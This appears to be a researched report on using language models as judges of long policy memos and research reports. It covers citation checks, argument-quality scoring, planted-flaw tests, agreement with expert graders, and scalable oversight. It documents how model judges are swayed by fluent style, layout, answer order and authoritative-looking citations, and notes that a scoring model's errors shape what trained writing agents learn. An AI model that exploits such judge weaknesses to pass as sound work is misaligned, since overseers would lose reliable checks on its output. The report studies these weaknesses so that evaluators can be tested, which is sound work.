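A perfect score on a citation check shows only that the memo agrees with its sources. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) makes this point about two common evaluation tools, RAGAS and ARES, which test whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text but not whether that text was a suitable source. If a company that sells toll cameras published a brochure claiming that flat charges cut traffic by 30 percent, a memo that quoted the brochure correctly would pass.

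Models can rate source quality directly, but their ratings may be generous. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) had a model and 11 computer science doctoral students rate 30 references from 1 to 5. The model's average was 4.02 and the students' was 3.38.

| Criterion | Model | Students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.65 | 3.07 | 0.58 |
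| Authority | 4.26 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
| Timeliness | 4.15 | 3.40 | 0.75 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the large gap on timeliness mainly to missing publication dates. The students couldn't easily tell how recent an undated source was, while the model could infer its age from the text and its training. This may explain why the students were unsure, but it doesn't show that the model inferred the ages correctly. Missing dates also can't explain why the model's scores were about 0.6 points higher than the students' on the other two criteria. The same general leniency probably accounts for most of the timeliness gap, with missing dates adding perhaps 0.15 points.

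Leniency would matter less if the model still separated strong sources from weak ones, but its authority scores varied only about half as much as the students'. Some of the students' extra variation may reflect disagreement among themselves. The study used 30 references, and its raters weren't specialists in most of the benchmark's subjects, so it can't establish whose scores were more accurate.

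When a source is dated, checking the date doesn't require a judge's opinion. Cheng and colleagues use a program to compare each source's date with the period the question covers, and they save copies of the web pages so that later checks use the same text. If a source has no date, a ministry could have the judge answer "unknown" instead of guessing.

Averaging the criteria can hide a weak source. Huang and colleagues' system rated a press release on the size of a travel market at 2 for authority, 3 for helpfulness and 5 for timeliness. Its average of 3.33 would rank it above a source with 3 on every criterion. A minimum score for authority would stop a recent date from making up for a lack of evidence, but authority is only a rough guide. An official report can rest on a poor survey, and a little-known researcher may have the best traffic data.

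### Reading only the memo or opening the sources

Many judges receive only the text they are grading. They can still detect some sourcing faults, but most require the sources.

| Fault | Judge that reads only the memo | Judge that opens the cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim has no citation | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| The cited source does not exist | Only if it recognizes the fake | Usually, when the search finds nothing |
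| The source contradicts the claim | Only if it already knows the facts | Can detect it |
| The memo removes the source's "may" | Cannot detect it | Can detect it |
| The source's method is weak | Can only guess from the publisher or title | Can detect it if the source describes its method |
| Ten citations share one dataset | Only if the memo reveals it | Can detect it if the sources name their data |
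| The memo leaves out a contrary study | Only if it remembers the study | Only if a cited source mentions the study |

A judge that reads only the memo mostly grades how well sourced it looks, and authoritative-looking citations may sway it. Even ScholarQA-CS2 can give half credit for a citation when the judge has only the source's title. A memo with 30 invented references to government reports could therefore score well on sourcing.

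Relying on a model's memory is particularly risky for political claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence, but notes that one is hard to keep complete and up to date. Even a judge given only the eight cities' traffic counts could notice that the memo left out one of the cities, which the judge might never learn from the memo's own sources.

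A judge uses more tokens when it opens the sources. In Huang and colleagues' system, evaluating references took about 9,750 tokens per question, almost twice as many as evaluating the finished report, even though they had shortened the web pages. A ministry with a limited budget could have the judge open sources only for the claims that the recommendation depends on, and use the savings to search for studies that the memo doesn't cite.

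## Judging the quality of arguments

A memo can report every source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers usually divide argument quality into three dimensions, and a paragraph can be strong on one and weak on another.

### Three dimensions of quality

The table follows the definitions given by Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*.

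| Dimension | Main question | What a grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Do the premises justify the conclusion? | Whether each premise is believable and relevant, and whether together they are enough |
| Rhetorical | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Clarity, tone, order, emotional appeal and the writer's credibility |
| Dialectical | Does the argument help settle the dispute? | Whether the audience could accept it as a contribution, whether it moves the discussion forward, and whether it answers objections |

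Suppose the congestion-charge memo contains this paragraph:

> The city across the river began charging drivers $6 a day in 2024. Traffic in its center fell by 15 percent within a year, so the same charge would cut our traffic by 15 percent. Some residents call the charge unfair, but most low-income workers here already take the bus. Meanwhile, ambulances sit in traffic every morning.

The logic has two gaps. The premise about the other city is relevant, and the traffic counts may well confirm it, but something else could have caused part of the fall. If traffic also fell by 6 percent that year in similar cities without a charge, the charge probably accounts for only about 9 of the 15 percentage points. Even that effect might not carry over to a city with worse buses. With a 9 percent fall, 36,400 cars would enter the center each weekday instead of 34,000. The city would collect slightly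 more, about $55 million instead of $51 million, but get much less of the traffic relief the charge is meant to provide.

The rhetoric is better. The paragraph is short and clear, and the mention of ambulances may move the mayor. But rhetorical quality depends on the reader, and the same detail might irritate a transport economist.

On the dialectical dimension, the paragraph both raises the objection about fairness and replies to it. But the reply offers nothing to low-income workers who drive, and the paragraph doesn't address the objection that the two cities may have different bus services.

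Revising the paragraph can improve one dimension while weakening another. Deleting the mention of ambulances would weaken the rhetoric without changing the causal claim. Adding the comparison with cities that have no charge would improve the logic, but it might make the memo less persuasive because the promised benefit would be smaller.

### Twelve models on short arguments

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) tested 12 models on each dimension separately, using 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from an online debate site. For each of 13,952 pairs of arguments, a crowdworker had chosen the better one on each dimension or called a tie. The models made the same comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model converted the verdicts into rankings.

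The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Command R families. The newest model dates from March 2025, so all were more than a year old when the study appeared. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the crowdworkers' verdicts when given three example verdicts on the same topic. The table compares its results with those of two simple strategies, averaged over the three dimensions.

| Strategy | Same verdict as the crowdworker | Published kappa | Spearman's correlation between rankings |
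|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Always choose the first argument | 47% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Choose at random | 36% | 0.29 | −0.01 |

These figures can't be Cohen's kappa as usually defined, although a kappa of 0.49 would normally count as moderate agreement. Under the usual definition, a rater who always gives the same answer scores exactly 0, and random choices should score about 0. The published 0.49 implies that chance agreement was only about 7 percent, but random choices matched the crowdworkers 36 percent of the time. If Llama chose each answer about as often as the crowdworkers did, chance agreement would be about 40 percent and kappa about 0.22.

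The correlations between the rankings are more trustworthy because random choices score close to 0 on them. Llama reached 0.48 on Spearman's measure and 0.33 on Kendall's, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. So Llama recovered part of the crowdworkers' ranking. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't measure how well people agreed with one another or tell how close Llama came to the limit set by their disagreement.

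Llama's Spearman correlations were almost identical on the three dimensions, at 0.48, 0.49 and 0.46. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. But the same pattern would appear if the crowdworkers and Llama mostly based all three judgments on one overall impression, which is known as the halo effect. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that rhetoric may affect a model's judgment of logic, since they didn't prompt it to ignore the other dimensions.

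A better test would use separate ratings from several people. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset suited to this test, in which experts, novices and language models rated 320 arguments on 15 dimensions.

Giving models a fuller account of the theory did not consistently help. In one version of the prompt, Ocampo and colleagues defined the parts of each dimension, such as whether the premises were sufficient, and told the model to consider them before answering. This raised Llama's Spearman correlation only from 0.44 to 0.47, and several other models did worse than with the simpler prompt.

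Repeating the test would not have identified the weakest judges. The small OLMo 2 model gave the same verdict on every pair in all three runs, yet its rankings barely correlated with the crowdworkers'. The arguments were mostly a few sentences long, so these results are weak evidence of how well a judge would follow reasoning across a 3,000-word memo.

Experts may not provide a more reliable standard, at least for persuasion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56 percent), compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance.

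### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of longer texts, using 631 opening speeches that averaged 614 words. Expert debaters delivered 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems wrote or assembled the rest. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The 23 models tested included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old.

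The strongest model judges ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. But they gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them.

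Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the human scores may be less extreme because each is an average of 15 ratings. That could explain why individual speeches differ less in the human scores, but it can't explain the gap for the GPT-2 speeches as a group, because averaging the ratings for each speech first doesn't change the group's average. More likely, the model judges were harsher on weak speeches or the people were more forgiving. We can't tell from the ratings who was right about the arguments, because each rating combines relevance, style, factual accuracy and argument strength in a single number.

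Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges they used rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the GPT judges, so self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Layout may have contributed, because GPT-4.1's speeches had tidy paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the debaters' speeches were transcripts of recordings. No humans rated the new speeches, so the judges' preference is not enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 argues better than an expert.

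### What persuasiveness reveals about soundness

A persuasiveness rating measures a reader's reaction, so it is evidence of soundness only if the reader checks the reasoning and lowers the rating for any faults. A mayor who knows little about traffic forecasting might find the paragraph about the city across the river entirely convincing.

Whether an argument persuades depends heavily on its audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 83 papers, cites two studies in which readers' personalities or beliefs often affected persuasion more than the argument's language did. If a model's ratings match those of a crowd, the model has learned what persuades that crowd, but it might still be wrong about what would persuade a mayor, and it might be bad at finding logical gaps.

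The available data make this problem worse. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found particular interest in the rhetorical dimension. They think one reason is that online debate sites already record which arguments users found persuasive. Anyone choosing a model to judge policy memos should therefore check whether it did well on tests of persuasion or of logic.

### Style and substance in a Polish exam

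The Polish study of answers to an appeals-board exam, described earlier through Nagl's review, shows how much the quality of an answer's style can differ from the quality of its substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade the three model-written judgments that the official examiners failed. Each cell lists the scores for the judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, in that order.

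| Criterion | Maximum | Examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Flow of the logic | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **37, 30, 8** | **88, 90, 85** |

GPT-4o's style scores for the two better-written judgments were within a point of the examiners', but it gave Bielik's an 8 where they gave a 3. It scored substance far more generously, and the first two criteria account for more than three-quarters of the extra points it awarded. Claude's judgment cited articles of law that don't exist, and GPT-4.1's addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

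GPT-4o also barely distinguished between the three. Its totals were within 5 points of one another, while the examiners' were 29 points apart.

Fluent writing can mislead people too. According to Karp and colleagues, the judgments at first seemed legally valid to the examiners, who found the faults only when they read more closely. This suggests that a ministry could miss faults if it checks its judge by having a busy official skim a few memos.

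The study covers only three judgments and one judge, a model from 2024. Newer models have done better on other legal exams, as GPT-5 did in *GradeLegal*. But *GradeLegal* measured agreement on whole answers, so a judge could do well there and still miss a particular kind of fault.

### Planting a known flaw

A more direct test is to insert one known flaw into a sound text and see whether the score falls. The researcher only needs to know that the altered version deserves a lower score, not what score the original deserves.

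*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested automatic reviewers, which are systems that read a paper and write a review, on nearly 150 AI research papers edited to contain faulty reasoning. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or removed the conditions under which a finding held. Others added a conclusion that the results didn't support, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. Harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, served as a control. The systems reviewed every version of each paper.

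When flaws are planted in a paper's reasoning, a good reviewer should on average become more critical, discuss the reasoning more and give a lower score. The planted flaws had no significant effect on the systems' reviews. The systems may still have detected some flaws, because a review also covers matters such as novelty, and one fault may not change the overall verdict. But a ministry that relied on overall scores from such a system would have little protection against faulty reasoning.

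Newer models do much better when they only have to compare two versions. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) uses 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment proposals. In each pair, one version was rewritten by a model to include a flaw in the method. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changed about 20 of them. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sound version both times, which guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time.

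Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 78 percent of pairs and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 43 percent. These figures probably understate how well the models detect flaws in general, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had found easy. The answer key was also imperfect. Human reviewers with graduate training in computer science checked a sample, and the researchers estimate from it that 86 percent of the pairs were valid. A perfect judge would score about 90 percent if it could only guess on the rest.

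In *Tampered ML*, the judge sees the sound version beside the flawed one, so it can tell exactly which detail differs. A ministry usually grades one memo at a time, so the judge would have to find any flaw without a sound version for comparison.

In *Tampered ML*, Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound version in only one of the two orders. In 92 percent of these cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw, according to another model that checked the explanations. So the model could often recognize the flaw but still preferred the flawed version when the order changed. In one example, a model described the same decision to exclude failed cases as a "red flag" in one order and as a perfect solution in the other.

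Models also favored flawed designs that were more specific, more open about their procedure or closer to common practice. They could favor a flawed policy memo for the same reasons. Suppose an analyst compares traffic after the charge with traffic in the previous January, when road repairs sent thousands of extra cars through the center. Stating the exact dates and disclosing the repairs makes the memo more transparent, but the comparison still exaggerates the effect of the charge.

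### A planted-flaw test for memos

A ministry could adapt these methods by making one edit at a time to memos that its experts consider sound. The first three flaws below are based on Dycke and Gurevych.

| Edit | Sound version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Less traffic made the buses faster. | Faster buses reduced the traffic. |
| Correlation presented as cause | Traffic fell in the year after the charge began. | The charge cut traffic within a year. |
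| Missing condition | The charge would cut traffic if the city also added buses. | The charge would cut traffic. |
| Missing option | The memo compares all four options. | The memo leaves out parking fees with bus lanes. |
| Harmless control | The charge would apply in the city center. | The charge would apply in the city centre. |

The judge must receive enough information to detect the flaw. For the reversed cause, the memo could report that traffic fell in January and buses became faster in March. For the missing option, the instruction could list the four options the mayor asked about. Without that list, the judge might reasonably assume the mayor had already ruled out the missing option.

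Suppose the sound memos average 80 points, the harmless edits 79 and the versions with a reversed cause 77. The flaw has lowered the average score by 2 points compared with the harmless edits. If the rubric calls for a 10-point deduction, the judge's scores reflect only a fifth of it. The judge's written reasons would help show whether it failed to detect the flaw or detected it and deducted too little. Five pairs of memos would usually be enough to detect a 10-point drop if the scores were as noisy as those in Sunkavalli's audit.

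The ministry should also count false alarms, since a judge that reports a causal error in every memo would catch all the planted ones. *FLAWS* (Xi et al., 2025) had models point out errors inserted into scientific papers and counted an attempt as a success if any of the passages a model picked contained the error. A model can score higher under such a rule by picking more passages, which wouldn't help an official who has to check them all.

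Finally, the ministry could vary the style along with the logic. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test in which seven judges saw sound and flawed short answers in a plain version, a more formal and authoritative version, and a version with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. Subtler flaws were only slightly harder to catch (a correlation of about 0.12), although GPT-4o rated the subtlety. For memos, the most useful test would compare a sound memo in plain prose with a flawed one in polished prose. A judge that preferred the flawed memo would be giving more weight to style than to logic.

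A judge that does well on plain versions could still fail this test. When Lai and colleagues added misleading features to wrong answers, the error rates of seven small models rose most in mathematics, the subject where they had been most accurate. The average increase there was 11 percentage points.

### Valid disagreements and plain faults

Romberg and colleagues defend perspectivism, the view that several assessments of the same argument's quality may all be valid. They note that people usually agree only moderately about argument quality, and they attribute part of the disagreement to readers' different values, experiences and backgrounds. A majority label removes minority views, even reasonable ones, and could go out of date if the minority later becomes the majority.

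They therefore want researchers to keep each person's ratings and record who gave them. Only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed include individual ratings, and only five had raters selected to balance characteristics such as gender or political ideology. A judge trained on the other datasets could learn the preferences of whoever was available, often students.

Some faults are faults whatever the reader's values. Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish between maximal quality, what an argument should ideally achieve, and minimal quality, what it must at least achieve or avoid. Readers may disagree about whether the memo should discuss the ambulances, but citing a nonexistent law or reversing cause and effect is an error regardless of what they value. Romberg and colleagues accept that not all disagreement comes from subjectivity, so the two positions are compatible. It is harder to decide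 which faults fall below the minimum. For example, leaving out an option might be a plain fault if the mayor asked for it, but a defensible choice of scope otherwise.

Even when everyone agrees that a claim is faulty, they may disagree about how much it matters. Suppose the flat charge deserved 9 out of 10 for cutting traffic when the forecast was a 15 percent fall, but deserves only 7 once the analyst corrects the forecast to 9 percent. With *w* as the weight on traffic and the other marks unchanged, the charge now beats parking fees with bus lanes only if

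7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must be above 0.6 instead of 0.43. A mayor who puts half the weight on traffic should switch to parking fees with bus lanes. One who puts 70 percent on traffic should still adopt the charge, and one who puts 30 percent on it should have rejected the charge anyway.

A ministry could therefore have its experts agree on whether the memo contains each plain fault, and require the judge to match their answer. For how persuasive the memo is, or how many points to deduct for a fault, the ministry would keep every expert's score and check whether the judge's score falls within their range.

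## How well model judges match experts on whole reports

A ministry that ranks memos or sends weak ones back needs a verdict on each memo as a whole, not only on its balance, sources or arguments. In studies that compare models' overall verdicts with experts', agreement ranges from 31 to 94 percent. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared and what they counted as a match.

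*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's judgments of which of two AI-written research reports was better with those of 50 people who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' grades for AI-written investment reports with those of eight experts. The table shows their results alongside three others.

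| Study | Texts | Possible verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Computer science reports | First, second or tie | Judge with expert 52%, expert with expert 55% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on AI experiments | First or second | Judge with expert 68%, expert with expert 58% |
| Chen and colleagues | Research reports in Chinese | First, second or tie, worked out from scores | Judge with experts' average 71%, expert with expert 68% |
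| Haque and colleagues | Investment reports | Poor, fair, good or excellent | Judge with expert 31 to 80%, depending on the model |
| Bao and colleagues | Answers to policy questions | 0 to 5 | Judge within one point of expert 94% |

Only the last row concerns public policy, and those texts are answers to single questions, not memos.

### Ties, chance and the ceiling

LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 1,944 test cases with texts that average about 9,250 tokens, roughly twice the length of a 3,000-word memo. Seven models, one of them in two modes, judged the texts under up to four kinds of instruction. They were right 56 percent of the time on average, which Chen and colleagues describe as only slightly above a random baseline of 50 percent.

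That baseline is wrong for most of the benchmark, because a tie counts as a separate answer. If the experts' scores tie on 10 percent of pairs, a judge that flips a coin between the two reports will be right on half of the other 90 percent, or 45 percent of all pairs. A judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" will be right a third of the time.

Ties can also make a useful judge look worse than random guessing. LongJudgeBench counts a judge as wrong when it gives two reports the same score, unless the experts' scores also tie. On one set of 640 research reports, judges without a rubric were right only 42 percent of the time. Yet their scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.29 with the experts' scores, so they must have favored the report the experts rated higher more often than the other one. Ties and runs that produced no score probably explain the low figure.

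Hwang and colleagues let their experts call ties, and often only one of two experts did. They report that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement between experts from 55 to 82.9 percent. But half credit could add at most 22.5 points, so the 82.9 percent figure probably reflects full credit. If so, two experts chose opposite winners in only about 17 percent of pairs.

Artiles and colleagues did not allow ties, so two experts would agree by chance 50 percent of the time. If Hwang and colleagues' experts each called ties on 20 percent of pairs, they would agree by chance 36 percent of the time (0.2² + 0.8²/2). Cohen's kappa between two experts, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.30 in Hwang and colleagues' study and 0.16 in Artiles and colleagues' study, although raw agreement was higher in the latter.

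Five people judged each of Artiles and colleagues' ten pairs. Because they often disagreed, no judge could have matched more than 76 percent of their individual choices, even by always siding with the majority. GPT-5.5 matched 68 percent, which is close to that limit. But with only ten pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 percent, so the study can't establish that the model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other.

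### What rubrics and references add

Rubrics and reference texts helped the judges on some parts of LongJudgeBench and hurt them on others. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight judges, counting the model with two modes twice.

| What the judge assessed | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 42% | 48% | 42% |
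| Structure of scientific surveys | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | Not tested |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 55% | 55% | 82% |

On the first set, the judges' accuracy ranged from 38 to 64 percent without a rubric and from 69 to 72 percent with one. Their average rank correlation with the experts rose less, from 0.37 to 0.49, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from fewer ties.

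The rubric made all eight judges less accurate on the content of surveys and on medical reviews. With the rubric, GPT-5.2 tended to rank survey content in the opposite order to the experts (a correlation of −0.34). A ministry should therefore test its judge both with and without the rubric.

References helped most when the judge only had to check a final answer. Across the first five rows of the table, they raised average accuracy only from 52 to 54 percent. A policy memo has no final answer to check, so a reference memo might help about as little.

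Length doesn't fully explain the judges' errors. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer in only three of the six datasets. Some errors came from a lack of subject knowledge. One report of about 14,000 tokens was supposed to explain a recent feature of Anthropic's software but mostly described a different one. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. A judge could similarly accept a memo that treated evidence from low-emission zones, which charge or ban only polluting vehicles, as evidence about congestion charges.

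### One report or a whole system

Developers often need to know which AI system writes better reports on average. This is easier to judge than which of two individual reports is better. Hwang and colleagues tested both kinds of judgment. Five experts ranked three reports at a time on the same question, after spending 45 to 50 minutes reading them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports on relevance, coverage and two measures of citation quality. The study covered 200 questions and six systems.

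| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way, and three of the four mismatches involved Elicit. Leaving Elicit out raises the correlation for systems to 0.70, but Hwang and colleagues already knew by then that Elicit was the main source of disagreement. They suggest that converting all the reports to one format may have led human readers to rate Elicit's reports lower.

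Averaging over many questions makes rankings of systems more reliable than judgments of a single pair of reports. If a judge prefers the better system's report on 60 percent of questions and its errors are independent, that system will win a majority of 100 questions about 97 percent of the time. Averaging would not remove a bias for or against everything one system writes, which may be what happened with Elicit.

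### How different the texts are

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems.

| Systems compared | Expert with expert | Judge with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55% | 43% |
| Three best | 57% | 45% |
| All six | 55% | 52% |
| Three of very different quality | 64% | 71% |
| Two of very different quality | 73% | 84% |

Both agreement figures for this judge, 84 percent and 43 percent, are accurate, but the lower one is more relevant to a ministry choosing between two competent drafts.

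Bao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between their judge's scores and those of doctoral candidates in public policy. A wide spread of quality also helps explain this result. In a separate test of ten answers, their judges' average scores ran from 1.25 to 5 out of 5. If the candidates' scores had varied half as much and the judge's errors had stayed the same size, the correlation would have been about 0.66. The judge also checked answers for key points, which is easier than grading a memo.

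Agreement figures can become less relevant as systems improve. The judge in DeepResearchGym, a benchmark for research agents, reached a kappa of 0.72 with people in a comparison of seven systems, according to Hwang and colleagues' review of benchmarks. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used that benchmark to score two versions of their research agent, and the judge gave the versions 99.95 and 99.99 out of 100 for depth. Agreement on a mixed group of systems is poor evidence that a judge can distinguish between two such similar ones.

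### How much the experts know, and how long they read

Hwang and colleagues tested whether a model judge's agreement with experts depends on how well the experts know the topic. In one round, four experts judged reports on 20 questions in or near their own fields. In another, five experts wrote 25 questions on topics they knew intimately and judged the answers. The judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65 percent of pairs in the first round and 57 percent in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that model judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts.

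That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rounds had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The second round also used different questions, an extra expert and a replacement for Elicit. On one measure, whether passages were relevant to the question, the judge agreed more often with the deep experts (55 percent compared with 43).

The experts also cared about different things. One expert's overall preferences mostly followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether sources supported the claims. The judge weighted all four measures equally, so it couldn't match both experts.

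When a ministry checks a judge's scores on a single criterion, such as fairness, its experts should rate the memos on that criterion rather than say which memo they prefer. In the first round, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25 percent of pairs but matched their coverage ratings on 58 percent.

The quality of human scores depends on how carefully people read the reports. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 to have the 640 research reports in Chinese and English annotated. Each report averaged about 10,000 tokens and had at least two annotators, so each grading cost less than $2 on average. By contrast, Haque and colleagues found in preliminary work that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one investment report. Hurried reading may be one reason model judges and people agreed so little on the 640 reports.

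### How much depends on the model

Haque and colleagues had experts and model judges grade four AI-written reports for each of eight companies on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0.16 |

GPT-5 and Gemini differ by 26 points in agreement with the experts but very little in correlation. Gemini most likely ordered the reports almost as well as GPT-5 but graded more harshly or more leniently than the experts. An anchor set could correct much of that bias, but it couldn't fix Sonnet's grades, which were barely related to the experts'.

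The choice of model mattered much less in computer science. When Hwang and colleagues repeated their test with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement with the experts stayed between 52 and 57 percent. They used the scores only to compare reports, so how harshly a judge scored mattered little. They also set the threshold for a tie so that each judge called ties about as often as the experts did.

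### Good grades and accurate forecasts

Investment reports make predictions that researchers can check within months, which is rarely possible with policy memos. Haque and colleagues compared forecasts from four AI agents and from professional analysts with companies' actual results.

| Agent | GPT-5's average grade, from 1 to 4 | Average forecast error | Claims their sources supported |
|---|---|---|---|
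| Gemini | 2.31 | 23% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 28% | 76% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 22% | 86% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17% | 53% |

The two agents with the best grades made the largest forecast errors. Analysts at one firm earned a grade of 2.84, higher than any agent's, and their forecast error of 17 percent was about the same as Grok's. But over six months, shares moved in the direction the analysts recommended 53 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 77 percent for the agents.

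The agents may have had an unfair advantage. Haque and colleagues generated the agents' reports after the analysts had published theirs, sometimes after the companies had announced their results, and relied on telling the agents to ignore later information. Four agents are also too few to measure how closely grades follow accuracy. Still, a judge can agree with experts about how thorough a report is without being able to tell whether its forecasts will come true. This could also be the case for a judge grading the report that forecasts a 15 percent fall in traffic.

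### How researchers check a judge

The most trustworthy check is to have experts score the texts without seeing the judge's scores, as Bao et al. and Artiles et al. did. It is easier to show experts the judge's scores and ask whether they are reasonable, but this can make even a useless judge look good. Suppose experts' own scores for a batch of memos average 74 with a standard deviation of 6, and they accept any score within 10 points of their own. If a judge gives every memo 74, experts will accept about 90 percent of its scores. If seeing the 74 also moves each expert's own score halfway toward it, they will accept more than 99 percent.

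Hwang and colleagues have evidence that experts defer to a model judge's answer when they see it. In 151 cases where an expert and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, they showed the experts the judge's answer, with its reasons where available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Some of the switches were probably sensible corrections, and experts switched more often when the topic was not their specialty. But a study in which experts rated only whether the judge's answers were acceptable would have counted most of these disagreements as successes.

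Agreement also looks too high when researchers adjust a judge's instructions using the same texts they test it on. Suppose a ministry tries 20 wordings of its prompt on 32 memos, and each wording would agree with experts 65 percent of the time in the long run. If the wordings' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 80 percent on those memos by luck. Similar wordings tend to produce the same errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller. Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 using the same reports that produced its 80 percent score. This probably made little difference, because they compared only three models and the gaps between them were large, but a fresh set of reports would give a fairer estimate.

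### The missing study

None of these studies measures how well a current model judges a long policy memo. Bao and colleagues studied the closest subject, but their texts were not memos, and they do not say how many answers the policy experts scored. *Sci2Pol* uses real policy briefs, but only a few people checked its judge. The other studies use long texts about science, medicine or finance, and most of the judge models they tested are now old.

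The missing study would use perhaps 100 memos written for real decisions, some by officials and some by AI systems, including many of similar quality. At least five policy experts would score every memo independently and record how much weight they gave each criterion. The researchers would first finalize the judging instructions using a separate set of memos, then compare several current models' scores with each expert's. They would report agreement on pairs of memos close in quality separately, along with how often each model and each expert would reject the same memos.

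The time needed would depend mostly on how carefully the experts read. Hwang and colleagues' experts took about 16 minutes per report. At that pace, five people could each score all 100 memos in roughly 130 hours combined. If each person spent ten hours per memo, which is less than Haque and colleagues found for investment reports, the same study would take 5,000 hours.

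## What this means for overseeing AI systems that write long documents

An AI system could write another 100 memos while five experts were still reading the first few of the original 100. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI output that is too long, too plentiful or too difficult for people to check in full. One such method is to use a model as a judge, which may filter out weak drafts, rank the rest, or supply the scores used to train the system that writes them.

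*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes how researchers trained AI agents to write research reports. They used 32 graphics processors for the agents and 192 for the model that scored the reports. People couldn't do the scoring at that scale, so the scoring model's errors influence what the agents learn to write.

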